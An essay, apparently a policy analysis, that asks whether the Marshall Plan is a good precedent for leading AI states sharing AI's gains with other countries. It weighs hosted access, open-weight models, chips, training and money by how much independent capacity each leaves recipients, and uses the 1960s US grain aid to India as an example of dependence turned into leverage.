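# Where the Marshall Plan Analogy Breaks Down for Sharing AI-Generated Abundance

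## What did the Marshall Plan share, and what would an AI leader share?

The Marshall Plan, formally the European Recovery Program, was an American programme of economic aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. It began in 1948 and ended in 1951 or 1952, depending on the account. Many people consider it the most effective foreign aid the United States has ever given, and its name has become shorthand for almost any large public effort. The magazine The American Interest (2018) repeated the columnist David Ignatius's count of about 8,000 search results for the phrase "We need a Marshall Plan for…".

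AI is a recent addition to that list. Some writers on AI policy expect the state whose companies or agencies hold the most capable AI systems, the leader, to gain wealth and power that other states cannot match. They want the leader to secure its lead first and then share the gains with other states, the recipients, in return for cooperation. This is the lead-then-share strategy. Most of these writers have the United States in mind, though much of their reasoning would apply to China if it were ahead. The Marshall Plan appeals to them because a dominant country seems to have given away a great deal and come out stronger. Whether it is good evidence for AI depends on what the United States gave and why that worked.

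### The European Recovery Program

George Marshall, then Secretary of State, proposed the plan in a speech at Harvard on 5 June 1947. He offered no detailed scheme. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as saying that leading the design of a recovery plan was "the business of the Europeans". The United States would help draft the plan and later support it. Sixteen countries met in Paris that July to start work. Marshall had not excluded the Soviet Union, but Moscow refused to take part and pressed its satellites to refuse too. The aid became law on 3 April 1948.

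The Marshall Plan's total is usually given as $13.3 billion for 16 countries, or $143 billion in 2017 money according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). Estimates range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion because historians disagree about when the plan ended and which related programmes to count. Britain received about a quarter of the money that went to individual countries, France 21%, Italy 12%, West Germany 11% and the Netherlands 8%. Iceland got $29 million. Congress appropriated $4 billion for the first year, about 13% of the federal budget. Funding fell from $6.2 billion for the first fifteen months to $4.1 billion and then $2.3 billion in the next two years. The US government had made clear at the start that its contribution would fall each year.

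Nearly all of this was a gift. The American Interest gives the split as $11.8 billion in grants and $1.5 billion in loans. The Congressional Research Service's breakdown by type differs a little, but grants come to roughly nine-tenths on either count:

| Form of support | Estimated spending, $ billions |
| --- | --- |
| Grants for commodities | 11.11 |
| Grants for specific projects | 0.56 |
| Grants for technical assistance | 0.03 |
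| Loans for commodities | 1.14 |
| Guarantees for American investors | 0.03 |

The United States had a practical reason to lend so little. Europe could not earn enough dollars to pay for its American imports. Officials called this shortage the dollar gap, and new dollar debts would have widened it.

Marshall Plan grants reached Europe mostly as goods rather than cash. A European importer ordered wheat or a machine tool through normal commercial channels, and American aid dollars paid the seller. For each dollar of grant aid, the recipient government had to set aside a dollar's worth of its own currency in a "counterpart fund". It could spend that fund on power plants, railways or housing if the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), the American agency in charge, approved the project. Britain used its fund to pay down debt instead. By the end of 1951 these funds had made available the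 equivalent of about $8.6 billion, so the aid gave countries goods and also gave their governments money to invest.

Early shipments included large amounts of food, animal feed, fertiliser and fuel. Between early 1948 and 1949, the food-related share fell from roughly half to 27%, while raw materials and machinery rose from 20% to about half. Europeans spent around 70% of the ECA's dollars in the United States. By mid-1951 the agency had approved 139 joint projects worth $2.25 billion. Marshall money covered $565 million of this, and local capital covered most of the rest. At least 27 of the projects produced power and 32 modernised or expanded iron and steel works. Technical assistance cost less than half of one per cent of the total, yet it brought more than 6,000 European managers, technicians and workers to the United States to study production methods.

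### Three things an AI leader could hand over

The fullest list of what an AI leader might share is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper sorts the options into AI resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds.

Resources are the compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods that a country needs to build or adapt AI for itself. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the most expensive. Governments could pool compute and ration it among researchers, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN. They could also subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries, or pay for training centres. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, have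 planned an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital package for Kenya. But these resources depend on each other, because a country that lacks engineers can do little with a shipment of chips, and engineers tend to emigrate if they have no chips to work with.

Sharing access means letting others use finished systems. This is usually hosted access, in which the model runs on the supplier's computers, users reach it over the internet, and the supplier can switch it off. The alternative is an open-weight model, which nobody can recall because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Access can be expensive for users even when it costs the supplier little. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025 a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise the price, as donors do with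 vaccines. The Export-Import Bank of the United States already finances foreign purchases of American AI, but on a far smaller scale than the Marshall Plan, with nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023.

An AI leader could share its financial proceeds. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and enlarge their foreign aid budgets, or a multilateral fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, so Dennis and colleagues think they may value it more than goods worth the same amount.

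Two of these forms resemble what the United States provided from 1948. Financial transfers are like the ECA's dollars, except that Marshall dollars were tied to approved purchases. Chips, data centres and training programmes are like the machinery and the study tours. Hosted access differs because the leader still owns the system, whereas an American turbine delivered to a French power station belonged to the French. Yet a leader that wants to share and also stay ahead has good reason to prefer hosted access. Dennis and colleagues observe that buying chips for other states will often run against a leading state's incentives, and they recommend controlled access as a way to spread the use of AI while limiting misuse. The form of sharing that a leader would find easiest to offer is therefore probably the one least like Marshall aid.

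### Benefit sharing and power-sharing

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three reasons people want AI's gains shared: to speed growth in poorer countries, to give those countries control over their own technology, and to serve the foreign-policy aims of leading states. The lead-then-share strategy is based on the third. A state that fears losing an AI race may cut corners on safety to keep up, but it may do better by not racing if the leader credibly promises it a share of the gains.

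For that argument, Dennis and colleagues cite Michel Justen, an AI governance researcher who developed it in 2024 from the US government's perspective. Justen argues that sharing benefits could draw states into a coalition that regulates AI development and keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. It could also protect the American lead, on the theory that a country far enough ahead can slow down for safety work without being overtaken. A rival might accept defensive AI tools in exchange for halting its risky projects, and an ally with a key place in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, might accept money and protection in exchange for tighter export controls.

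Justen then draws a distinction that the Marshall comparison needs, between benefit sharing and power-sharing. Benefit sharing gives others gains from AI without much changing who holds power, such as aid money, medical technology, or monitored use of a model. Power-sharing gives them assets or decision rights that do change it, such as the parameters of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), offensive military technology, or a veto over what the leader builds next. Justen admits the line is blurry, since a large enough irrevocable payment starts to look like power. Benefits alone may also not be enough to win the biggest concessions. If Washington wanted China to stop developing the most advanced AI, Beijing would have to consider what it would still have if Washington later changed its mind.

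Justen briefly cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent for strategic benefit sharing led by the United States. In Justen's account, American money and modern technology helped Western Europe recover quickly. In return, the United States got stronger alliances, markets for its goods, the spread of democratic capitalism, and a more stable continent that might otherwise have produced new wars. This is a fair summary of the results, though historians disagree about how much of the recovery the aid caused. But Justen does not explain what made the exchange work, which a policymaker hoping to repeat it with AI would need to know.

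It is also unclear whether the plan counts as benefit sharing at all. By the end of 1949, the ECA had authorised European steel mill projects worth more than $167 million, most of which used an advanced rolling process that Europe had hardly used before. The Congressional Research Service notes that members of Congress understood they were paying for stronger competitors to American business. Steel was central to economic and military strength in 1949. By Justen's own test, some of what the United States handed over looks like power, even if the Americans kept far more of it than they gave. An AI leader that shared benefits but held back power would be offering something narrower than the Marshall Plan did.

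### The other precedent

Two essays that helped to popularise lead-then-share thinking drew on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, rather than the Marshall Plan. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in AI and then offer the benefits to a widening circle of countries in return for their support. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described an offer in which other countries would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligent AI and agree not to build their own. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, echoes the nuclear programme even more clearly. In the version published by LawAI, a legal research organisation, member states would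 regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits broadly, and use export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Control over chips would serve the same purpose as control over enriched uranium in nuclear agreements.

The two programmes suggest different bargains. The State Department asked the Marshall countries to commit to production targets, stabilise their currencies, lower trade barriers, look for other sources of dollars, accept joint responsibility, and set up an organisation to coordinate the effort. Governments found some of this painful, but in the American view all of it served the recovery that the aid was paying for. The United States did not ask France, for example, to stop making steel. Under a bargain on the nuclear model, the recipient gives something up, and in the AI versions it gives up the ability to make what the leader is offering. The Marshall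 Plan is therefore weak evidence that states would accept such terms, however generous the leader.

Amodei's more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) keeps the earlier strategy and compares AI to nuclear weapons, but it names neither Atoms for Peace nor the Marshall Plan. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would make joining their coalition steadily more attractive, and staying outside it less so, until ideally the whole world had joined. The proposals for sharing benefits are modest compared with the Marshall Plan and include no grant programme. Amodei suggests trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic gains faster within the coalition, common approval rules for new drugs, and coordinated efforts to bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Separately, the Toda Peace Institute's *The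 Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that Amodei relies on the nuclear analogy but largely leaves out the institutions that the nuclear age produced. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the whole approach as contrary to American security interests.

By September the emphasis had moved to slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for doing this in three steps: outside evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026) reported that a follow-up essay in November set out "five central elements" for AI legislation. Keeping the lead is still the priority. Amodei argued that the United States could keep its advantage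 under coordinated pacing, and Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on the rivalry with China, insisted that democracies must lead and called their current advantage in compute "substantial". But the cooperation that Amodei now seeks from other governments includes restraint, which Marshall never had to secure with aid.

### How to test a historical analogy

Most differences between AI and the Marshall Plan's flour and tractors prove nothing about the analogy. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May offered a more disciplined way to compare cases in *Thinking in Time* (1986). As *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises it, decision makers should write down how the past case resembles the present one, how it differs, and what those likenesses and differences imply, and they should do this for several past cases. President Truman's response to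 North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 is an example of reasoning without this procedure. He thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and the German annexation of Austria. The Good Men Project quotes Neustadt and May's warning about the "seductive influence of an analogy".

The third step is the hard one, because it needs a rule for deciding which differences matter. A sensible rule is that a difference matters only if it removes a cause of the original success. Congress required that American ships carry half of all Marshall goods, whereas AI services travel by cable. That difference is irrelevant because nobody thinks the ships caused Europe's recovery. But if Europe recovered partly because it could keep and use the machines it received, then it matters if recipients cannot keep the new kind of aid. Anyone who wants to defend the analogy can use the same rule, by showing that the missing cause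 had little effect in 1948 or that something else could replace it.

Five features of the plan are the most plausible causes of its results, but each can be disputed on historical grounds, whether or not it applies to AI.

1. The aid built independent capacity, meaning what a recipient can still produce after the supplier stops supplying. The opposite is dependence, a recipient's exposure to loss if the supplies end. Coal burns once, but a power station goes on working after the donor has left.

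2. Donor and recipients feared the same thing. Large Communist parties in France and Italy seemed close to power, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic wanted to keep them out of it.

3. The United States needed the Europeans. It wanted customers for its exports and stable partners against the Soviet Union, so a Europe that stayed poor would have been costly for Americans as well. A leader whose AI systems could do most of what its partners do might not feel that pressure.

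4. The goods were safe to hand over. Wheat, cotton and fertiliser posed little danger to the country that sent them. Steel mills are a harder case, and advanced AI is harder again because it is dual-use, which is to say useful for both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes.

5. The American government controlled what it gave. Congress voted the money, an American agency spent it, and no private owner had to agree to part with the proceeds. The most capable American AI systems belong to companies.

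## Did Marshall aid leave Europe able to manage without it?

Marshall aid left Western Europe mostly able to manage economically without it, but still reliant on the United States for military protection. By 1951 nearly all the recipients had regained their 1938 level of output, and Western Europe kept growing after the grants ended. This economic success supports the case for sharing AI only if the aid helped cause it. Whether it did depends on how grants of dollars could help an economy become self-supporting, and on how much of that economy already existed before the grants arrived.

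### A shortage of dollars

Western Europe in 1947 had engineers, miners, established firms, working governments and much of its machinery. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) cites estimates that 80 to 90% of Italy's industrial capacity survived the war. Yet Italian industrial production in 1945 was 66% below its 1938 level, in large part because firms struggled to get raw materials in and finished goods out. The war had damaged 70% of Italy's roads and left 45% of its railway system unusable.

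Factories also needed imports, mainly from the United States. Before the war Germany had supplied much of Europe's coal, steel and machinery. But the Allies had planned to cut back German heavy industry after the war, and it was running far below capacity. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, by the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl, describes how Europe then had to buy these goods from American sellers, who wanted dollars.

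A country can earn dollars by exporting or it can borrow them. *Debt Diplomacy and Trust* (Rosier, 2021) explains that Europe had few opportunities to export and quickly used up the dollars it had. Private lenders could not lend enough to make up the difference, because governments restricted the movement of capital and most currencies were not convertible into dollars. *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023) puts the payments deficit at $9 billion a year in 1946 and 1947. Europe could not export until its factories ran, and the factories could not run without imports that only exports would pay for. Britain tried to lift its currency controls in 1947, but so many holders wanted to exchange their pounds that the government gave up after six weeks.

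More aid of the existing kind would probably not have been enough. According to Ritschl, the United States gave Europe more per year between 1945 and 1947 than under the Marshall Plan. The harsh winter of 1946–47 still disrupted food rationing and worsened shortages of coal and power. Members of Congress doubted that the existing programmes worked, and American officials faced the prospect of covering Europe's dollar deficit indefinitely.

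The law that followed, the Economic Cooperation Act (the first part of the U.S. Congress's *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948*), therefore aimed to make the participants "independent of extraordinary outside economic assistance" by the time the programme ended. Congress expected Europe to pay for its imports through ordinary trade and finance, not to become self-sufficient. Each recipient had to sign an agreement to raise production for this purpose, with projects in coal, steel, transport and food wherever practicable. The Act set an end date of 30 June 1952, after which the ECA had twelve months to deliver goods it had already authorised.

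### From a grant to an export

Suppose that a textile firm in the Italian town of Prato needed an American loom in 1949. If everything went well, the aid would work like this:

1. The Italian government asked the ECA for the loom, and the ECA checked the request against its priorities and approved it.
2. The ECA issued a letter of commitment, which bound the US government to pay. The American manufacturer shipped the loom and received dollars.
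3. The firm paid for the loom in lire, which went into Italy's counterpart fund, so nobody in Italy had to find dollars.
4. The firm's workers used the loom to make more cloth, or better cloth, than they could on the old one.
5. The firm sold some of the cloth to buyers who paid in dollars. Italy could then import cotton, or spare parts for the loom, without a grant.

The grant covered the first three steps once, but the last two could repeat for as long as the loom ran. Cloth sold in Italy could also help if it replaced cloth Italy would otherwise have bought with dollars. Food and coal mattered too, because a new loom is of little use if the workers are hungry or the power is off.

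The fourth and fifth steps are the weak points. A badly run firm may get little out of a good machine, and a firm that makes more cloth may not find foreign buyers for it.

### Trading without dollars

Europe could also manage with fewer dollars if its countries did not need them to trade with one another. In the late 1940s this trade ran through about two hundred bilateral agreements, as Oatley describes in *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe*. Trade grew quickly at first but had stopped growing by 1947.

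Under bilateral agreements, each pair of countries has to keep its trade roughly in balance. Suppose Italy owes West Germany $10 million for machinery, West Germany owes the Netherlands $10 million for food, and the Netherlands owes Italy $10 million for cloth. Each country is owed as much as it owes, but none can use the money due from one partner to pay the other. Once a country has used up the credit its partner allows, it must pay in gold or dollars or buy less.

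The European Payments Union solved this problem by adding up each member's balances with all the others. In the example, every country's total is zero, so no dollars need to move. The Union had 18 members and began operating in September 1950, with its rules backdated to 1 July. A member that owed money to the group as a whole could borrow up to a limit, and ECA funds backed the system. Members could then spend their scarce dollars on goods that only the United States could supply.

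This arrangement somewhat disadvantaged American exporters. CVCE (2012), a research centre on European integration, notes that members kept their currency restrictions against the dollar area while relaxing them towards one another. The United States was therefore using aid money to support a system that discriminated against its own goods. It had also temporarily set aside its larger goal of worldwide currency convertibility. The payments union had largely prepared its members for convertibility by the time they dissolved it in 1958, six years after the deadline in the Act. Europeans had gained a way to trade with one another that did not depend on new grants.

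### What Italian firms kept

The best evidence on whether the gains lasted within firms comes from the US productivity programme. Between 1952 and 1958 it brought roughly 24,000 Europeans to the United States on some 1,500 study tours, at a cost Giorcelli puts at 1.5% of Marshall Plan spending. The visitors spent four to six weeks touring factories whose products and methods their own firms could realistically hope to match within ten years. The hosts showed them current methods, though sometimes not the latest. Firms could also apply for loans to buy advanced American machines not sold in Europe.

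Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, used an unexpected budget cut to measure the effects of the Italian part of the programme. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions could apply for management training, machines or both. In 1952, after firms had applied, the United States cut the budget and limited the programme to one province in each region. Giorcelli compared firms that received help with firms that had applied for the same help but were outside the chosen provinces. Before the cut, the two groups had similar size, sales and productivity, and were growing at similar rates. The study followed them for fifteen years after the programme.

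Training managers in the United States had lasting benefits for their firms. Within a year, the firms' productivity (output after allowing for the labour and capital used) rose 15% relative to the comparison firms. After fifteen years the gain was 49.3% and still growing, and 90% of the trained firms had survived, against 68% of the comparison group.

New machines helped less. Productivity rose gradually for about ten years and then levelled off. The appendix to the 2019 study still shows a gain of about 11% at year fifteen, and the firms that got machines had also been much less likely to close. Giorcelli therefore overstated the case in *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, a summary for Microeconomic Insights, by writing that in the long run these firms were "no better off" than those left out.

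The percentages below come from the study and Giorcelli's appendix, with some converted from logarithms. The productivity and export figures cover only firms that survived the full fifteen years.

| Help received | Productivity gain after 15 years | Rise in the chance of exporting after 15 years | Closure rate as a share of the comparison firms' rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management training | 49% | 29 percentage points | 29% |
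| Machines | about 11% | 5 percentage points | 41% |
| Both | about 86% | 32 percentage points | 16% |

Giorcelli estimates that combining training with new machines added a further 12.1% to productivity over fifteen years, beyond the separate effects of each. This is probably because trained managers got more out of the machines. More than 90% of the trained firms adopted the American practices within three years, including regular maintenance and proper tracking of orders, and they were still using them fifteen years later.

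The export figures are directly relevant to the loom in Prato. Machines alone made a firm only slightly more likely to start exporting, and they did not measurably increase foreign sales by firms that already exported. Firms that received training did much better on both measures. The study does not separate dollar sales from other exports, so it cannot show how much the machines or the training eased the dollar shortage. But it suggests that the last step in turning a grant into exports depended heavily on what people in the firm knew how to do.

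The study has other limits. Much of the programme took place after the Marshall Plan had ended, with money from the American aid programme that replaced it. Firms that applied were larger and more productive than those that did not, so the results may not hold for the weakest firms. Competitors seem to have learned little from the managers who made the trip, 88% of whom were still at the same firms fifteen years later.

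Public works also left lasting gains. Marshall money financed 14,912 reconstruction projects in Italy, with just over half of the funds going to roads and railways. The effect is hard to measure because officials may have sent more money to places that were already promising. To avoid this problem, Bianchi and Giorcelli used the Allied bombing of 1943–45, which was aimed largely at helping troops advance. Heavier bombing led to larger grants, but where the bombs fell had little to do with a province's economic prospects.

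Provinces with larger grants later grew 10 to 20% more of the main crops. Harvests of perishable fruit roughly tripled, while nuts, which keep for a long time, showed no clear change, as one would expect if better transport was the cause. The gains also began only after the first new roads and railways were finished, nearly ten years after the first air raids, so they were probably not just a recovery from the bombing.

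### Rebuilding what was already there

Economists still dispute how much the money itself added to growth, since it hardly exceeded 2.5% of the recipients' national income and some historians think the recovery was well under way before 1948. Even if the aid had a large effect, Europe was mostly restoring industry it had before the war, so officials could judge progress against the working industrial economy of 1938.

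Some of the rebuilding also added capacity. In Italy, some bombed railways got a second track, and some roads got extra lanes. Italy was also poor by modern standards. Giorcelli (2016), an early draft of the productivity study, notes that Italian income per person in 1951 was about the same as China's or Peru's in 2010, and argues that the results are relevant to developing countries.

That comparison is useful evidence about management training, but less useful evidence about building an industry from nothing. The firms eligible for the Italian programme already employed 48 people on average and had been in business for 12 years. They also kept balance sheets, which make it possible to study them now. The machines helped most where firms were already larger and more productive. A country without such firms would have had less use for the same machines.

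The same law also authorised aid to China, where the outcome gives a small reason not to put too much faith in the method of giving aid. It allowed up to $338 million under the provisions of the European programme that suited Chinese conditions, plus another $125 million on terms left to the president. The Nationalist government that the aid was meant to support lost the mainland to the Communists the following year. China is a poor test of economic aid, because this was a one-year programme during a civil war. Still, the European governments that received Marshall aid controlled their territory and could carry out an investment plan, and China shows that a donor cannot take this for granted.

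### Europe still needed American protection

American aid also continued after 1952. The U.S. Congress's *Mutual Security Act of 1951* combined military, economic and technical assistance in one programme to strengthen the defences of friendly countries. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 had already committed the United States to defending Western Europe, and American troops stayed there for decades.

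Europe's continued military dependence on the United States helped it become economically independent. To stop buying coal, steel and machinery with American aid, Western Europe needed to get them from Germany, but Germany's neighbours, above all France, feared what a rebuilt Germany might do. In Ritschl's account, the continued American military presence made it possible to revive German industry and replace American deliveries with German exports. The United States also pressed France hard to accept this. The Marshall Plan is therefore good evidence that aid can help countries support themselves, but these countries were under the donor's military protection at the time.

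The terms of the 1948 Act suggest a practical way to tell independent capacity from continuing dependence, which is to look at what a country would keep if aid stopped. The ECA could cut off a country that broke its agreement, or one that the United States no longer had a national interest in helping, and could cancel goods that were on order but had not arrived. The Act had no provision for taking back equipment already in use, such as a loom running in Prato.

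The test for any later scheme is therefore what recipients still have when the aid stops. This includes anything that keeps working and anything they can repair or replace with their own earnings. Food already eaten does not count, however badly people needed it, nor does protection that another country can withdraw.

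## Would shared AI build recipients' own capacity or keep them dependent?

Hosted access would be the easiest form of AI for a leader to share, but it leaves a recipient with very little once it stops. Trained specialists and open-weight models leave much more. In each case, the result also depends on how the recipient uses the help and whether it keeps its older ways of working in the meantime.

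Suppose a government office has 50 clerks who handle 1,000 benefit claims a day. It adopts a hosted AI model that lets ten clerks handle 3,000, and the other forty leave. A few years later the supplier switches the model off. Working at the old rate, the ten remaining clerks handle 200 claims a day. That is the office's independent capacity, and it depended on the supplier for the other 2,800. The office also handles 800 fewer claims a day than it did before it adopted the model. Judging whether shared AI builds capacity therefore requires asking both what a country can still do when supply stops and whether that is more than it could do at the start.

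### What each form of sharing leaves behind

| Form of sharing | What the recipient has the day after supply stops | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access | Documents, designs and code the model has already produced | Another model |
| Data centre run by a foreign firm | A building, a power supply and perhaps the chips | An operator, software, and chips if the firm owned them |
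| Chips the recipient owns | Working computers for some years | Engineers now, replacements later |
| Open-weight model | A complete working copy | Chips to run it on, and eventually a newer model |
| Training of specialists | Their skills, if they stay in the country | Equipment to work with |
| Money | Whatever the money bought | Depends on the purchase |

A data centre on home soil can leave a country dependent on foreign money, chips and operators, even if it resembles a power station built under the Marshall Plan. Governments often announce one as a step towards "sovereign AI", meaning AI that the country itself controls. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, surveyed these projects around the world and found that nearly all the European ones took at least part of their funding from outside the EU. The chips are foreign too. According to Dale, the American chip designer Nvidia has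 around 80% of the world market for AI processors. If a foreign operator leaves, it can take its engineers and software with it, leaving the country with a building and a good electricity connection but no working AI.

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), describes technology firms marketing local clouds and hardware bundles as "sovereignty as a service", when these products look like autonomy but deepen dependence. For a recipient's independence, the computers' location matters less than who owns them, who can run them, and who can turn them off.

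Recipients are less dependent when they own and operate their chips than when they rent them, because chips they own keep working whether or not the maker approves. But Dennis and colleagues discuss building adjustable controls into future AI chips so that suppliers could limit dangerous uses, though they say the idea needs much more research. If such controls ever let a supplier disable a chip remotely, owning it would leave a recipient almost as dependent as renting it.

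Training probably builds capacity best, judging by the Italian firms that were still using American management methods fifteen years after their managers' visits. Money may or may not build it, since a government can spend the same grant on a university department or on a year of subscriptions. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that giving technology can be better than giving money, because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions. They cite the benefits of telephones for education, health and small businesses in low-income countries. But their argument is about meeting people's needs, and a technology can do that very well while leaving the country that uses it dependent.

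### How dependence grows

Dependence can grow without anyone intending it. A health ministry that adopts one supplier's model will write its forms, software and staff rules around that model. Switching to a rival then means testing everything again in a service where mistakes hurt people, so the ministry renews the contract even when a rival is slightly better or cheaper. With each renewal, the ministry builds more around the model that it would have to redo if it switched.

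Meanwhile, the local industry shrinks. A domestic firm that sells translation or diagnostic software has to compete with a foreign service that aid has made nearly free, and it may close. Students see this and study something else. Larger subsidies make the problem worse because local firms find it harder to match the price.

A third difficulty is that even if a recipient owns its models and chips, better ones keep appearing. A loom delivered to Prato in 1949 also aged, but competing looms improved slowly. An AI model can fall well behind within a year. It still does what it did on the first day, but the country's software exporters now compete with firms that use better models, and its banks face attackers who use them too.

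Most countries would start with little AI infrastructure of their own. According to Song and colleagues, the United States hosts around 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, while most of the rest is in Europe. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. Western Europe had idle industry to restart in 1948, but much of the world has no AI equivalent.

### A machine, a subscription and an ageing model

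How much these differences matter depends on how long the supply lasts. Suppose a donor offers a country one of three gifts. The values here are invented and are in millions of dollars a year after running costs.

The first gift is a set of machines worth 100 a year, which lose 5% of their value annually once the donor stops maintaining them. The second is a subscription to a hosted frontier model, worth 150 a year because the supplier runs its best system and the country buys no chips, but worth nothing once it ends. The third is an open-weight model worth 100 a year while the donor keeps supplying new versions. After that, it loses 40% of its value annually as competitors move ahead.

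For some work, however, such as translating vaccination leaflets into Swahili, an old model remains just as useful after a better one comes out. The last row of the table therefore assumes that half of the open model's value comes from such work and never declines.

| Gift | Year 1 after aid ends | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Five-year total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 95 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 77 | 430 |
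| Subscription | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-weight model, all work competitive | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 138 |
| Open-weight model, half of work competitive | 80 | 68 | 61 | 56 | 54 | 319 |

The subscription is still the best gift if it lasts long enough. It is worth 50 a year more than the machines while the aid continues, but the machines earn 430 in the five years afterwards, so the aid must last about 8.6 years for the subscription to be worth more overall. To beat the open-weight model, it must last between 2.8 and 6.4 years, depending on how much of the work is competitive. A government should take the subscription if it trusts its supplier for a decade, but not if it expects trouble after the next American election. The zeros also overstate the subscription's value, because they are right only if the country has kept its clerks.

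### How a leader could use dependence

Dennis and colleagues, who on the whole favour benefit sharing, describe how it could turn into coercion. In the simplest case, sharing benefits everyone at first. A recipient builds its economic growth and public services on the leader's AI systems. Once the recipient can't easily do without them, the leader threatens to withdraw access unless it adopts a policy it would otherwise refuse. The leader need not have planned this, since the dependence outlasts the government that made the offer.

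A leader can also create bargaining power by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary sales. It could then offer to relax the restriction as part of a "benefit-sharing" agreement that mainly protects its lead. The recipient would be making concessions for access it would have had anyway.

Safety rules made in good faith can have a similar effect. Dennis and colleagues compare them to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons for everyone's security. The treaty also locked in an inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states that has become more contentious over time. Similarly, a donor of compute might insist on monitoring how recipients use it. Even if the monitoring were reasonable, recipients would still have less control over their own AI than they had hoped.

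These accounts describe what could happen but don't establish how often it would. Some milder cases have occurred. In May 2025 Malaysia announced that its national AI system would run on servers from the Chinese company Huawei, and Dale records that it quickly withdrew the plan after American pressure. According to Song and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates got secure access to advanced American compute by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. That looks more like a bargain than a threat, because the Emirates knew the terms before they came to rely on the supply. A threat made after a country has become dependent is harder to find in AI's short history, but American food aid provides an example.

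### American grain and Indian foreign policy

In 1954 Congress passed Public Law 480, under which the United States sold surplus crops abroad on very easy terms. India became a large customer and could pay in rupees. By the early 1960s it needed 3 to 4 million tons of imported grain a year, according to Think India's *The Green Revolution* (2011). The Globalist recounts that when a reporter asked an Indian official about the country's grain stocks, the official replied, "Our reserves are in the grain elevators in Kansas."

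The cheap grain may have weakened Indian farming in the meantime. According to a summary on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, recent historical research holds that India accepted the wheat to keep food cheap for factory workers, which undercut Indian farmers and reduced the grain they produced. GMWatch has a point of view, but it describes a familiar mechanism, in which local producers compete with a nearly free import.

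Then India's monsoon failed in 1965. *補遺・1960年代の米印経済関係* (Akita, 2017), a Japanese study of US-Indian economic relations, reports that the grain harvest fell to 72 million tons and that the United States sent 8 million tons, worth about $500 million. But after suspending aid during India's 1965 war with Pakistan, the United States under President Lyndon Johnson approved grain for only a few months at a time, a policy officials called the "short tether".

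Johnson wanted India to reform its farming, because its needs were on course to exceed what American harvests could supply. He also wanted better behaviour from its government, which kept criticising the war in Vietnam. In a February 1966 telephone call, which the Miller Center published as *No “One-Way Deal”*, Johnson told Orville Freeman, the Secretary of Agriculture, that he was waiting to see what kind of foreign policy the United States could have with India.

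The following month the White House promised $1 billion of food aid over 18 months. By November Johnson considered the promise kept and was holding back the next shipment. An *Editorial Note* on these calls from the State Department's Office of the Historian records Johnson telling Freeman that he wanted to know what the United States would get for its food in future. He complained that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, gave Americans "hell" in return. Johnson also had ordinary reasons for caution, since the American grain surplus had run down and the budget was tight.

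In a *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Bowles (1966), the American ambassador in Delhi, warned that even immediate approval would leave too few food ships arriving by mid-January, a month before an election. He wrote that the short tether policy had made rational long-term planning impossible in India. Indian critics were attacking their government so fiercely for its dependence that it had become reluctant to ask for help and had begun to understate its needs. It had also asked Canada, France and Australia for help, and Canada's representative in Delhi expected to supply 2 million tons.

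Johnson partly gave way that winter. Time reported that he had released 900,000 tons, enough to keep the ships coming until March. India kept criticising the war. Bowles had told Washington to expect this, since no nation can change its foreign policy overnight.

The effect of Johnson's pressure on Indian farming policy is harder to judge. India did put more money and effort into agriculture, as he wanted, but ThePrint notes that the country's agriculture minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, was already working towards self-sufficiency. It also reports that the Indian government found its reliance on aid humiliating. The pressure seems to have worked best where India already meant to do what Johnson wanted.

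### What ended the need for grain

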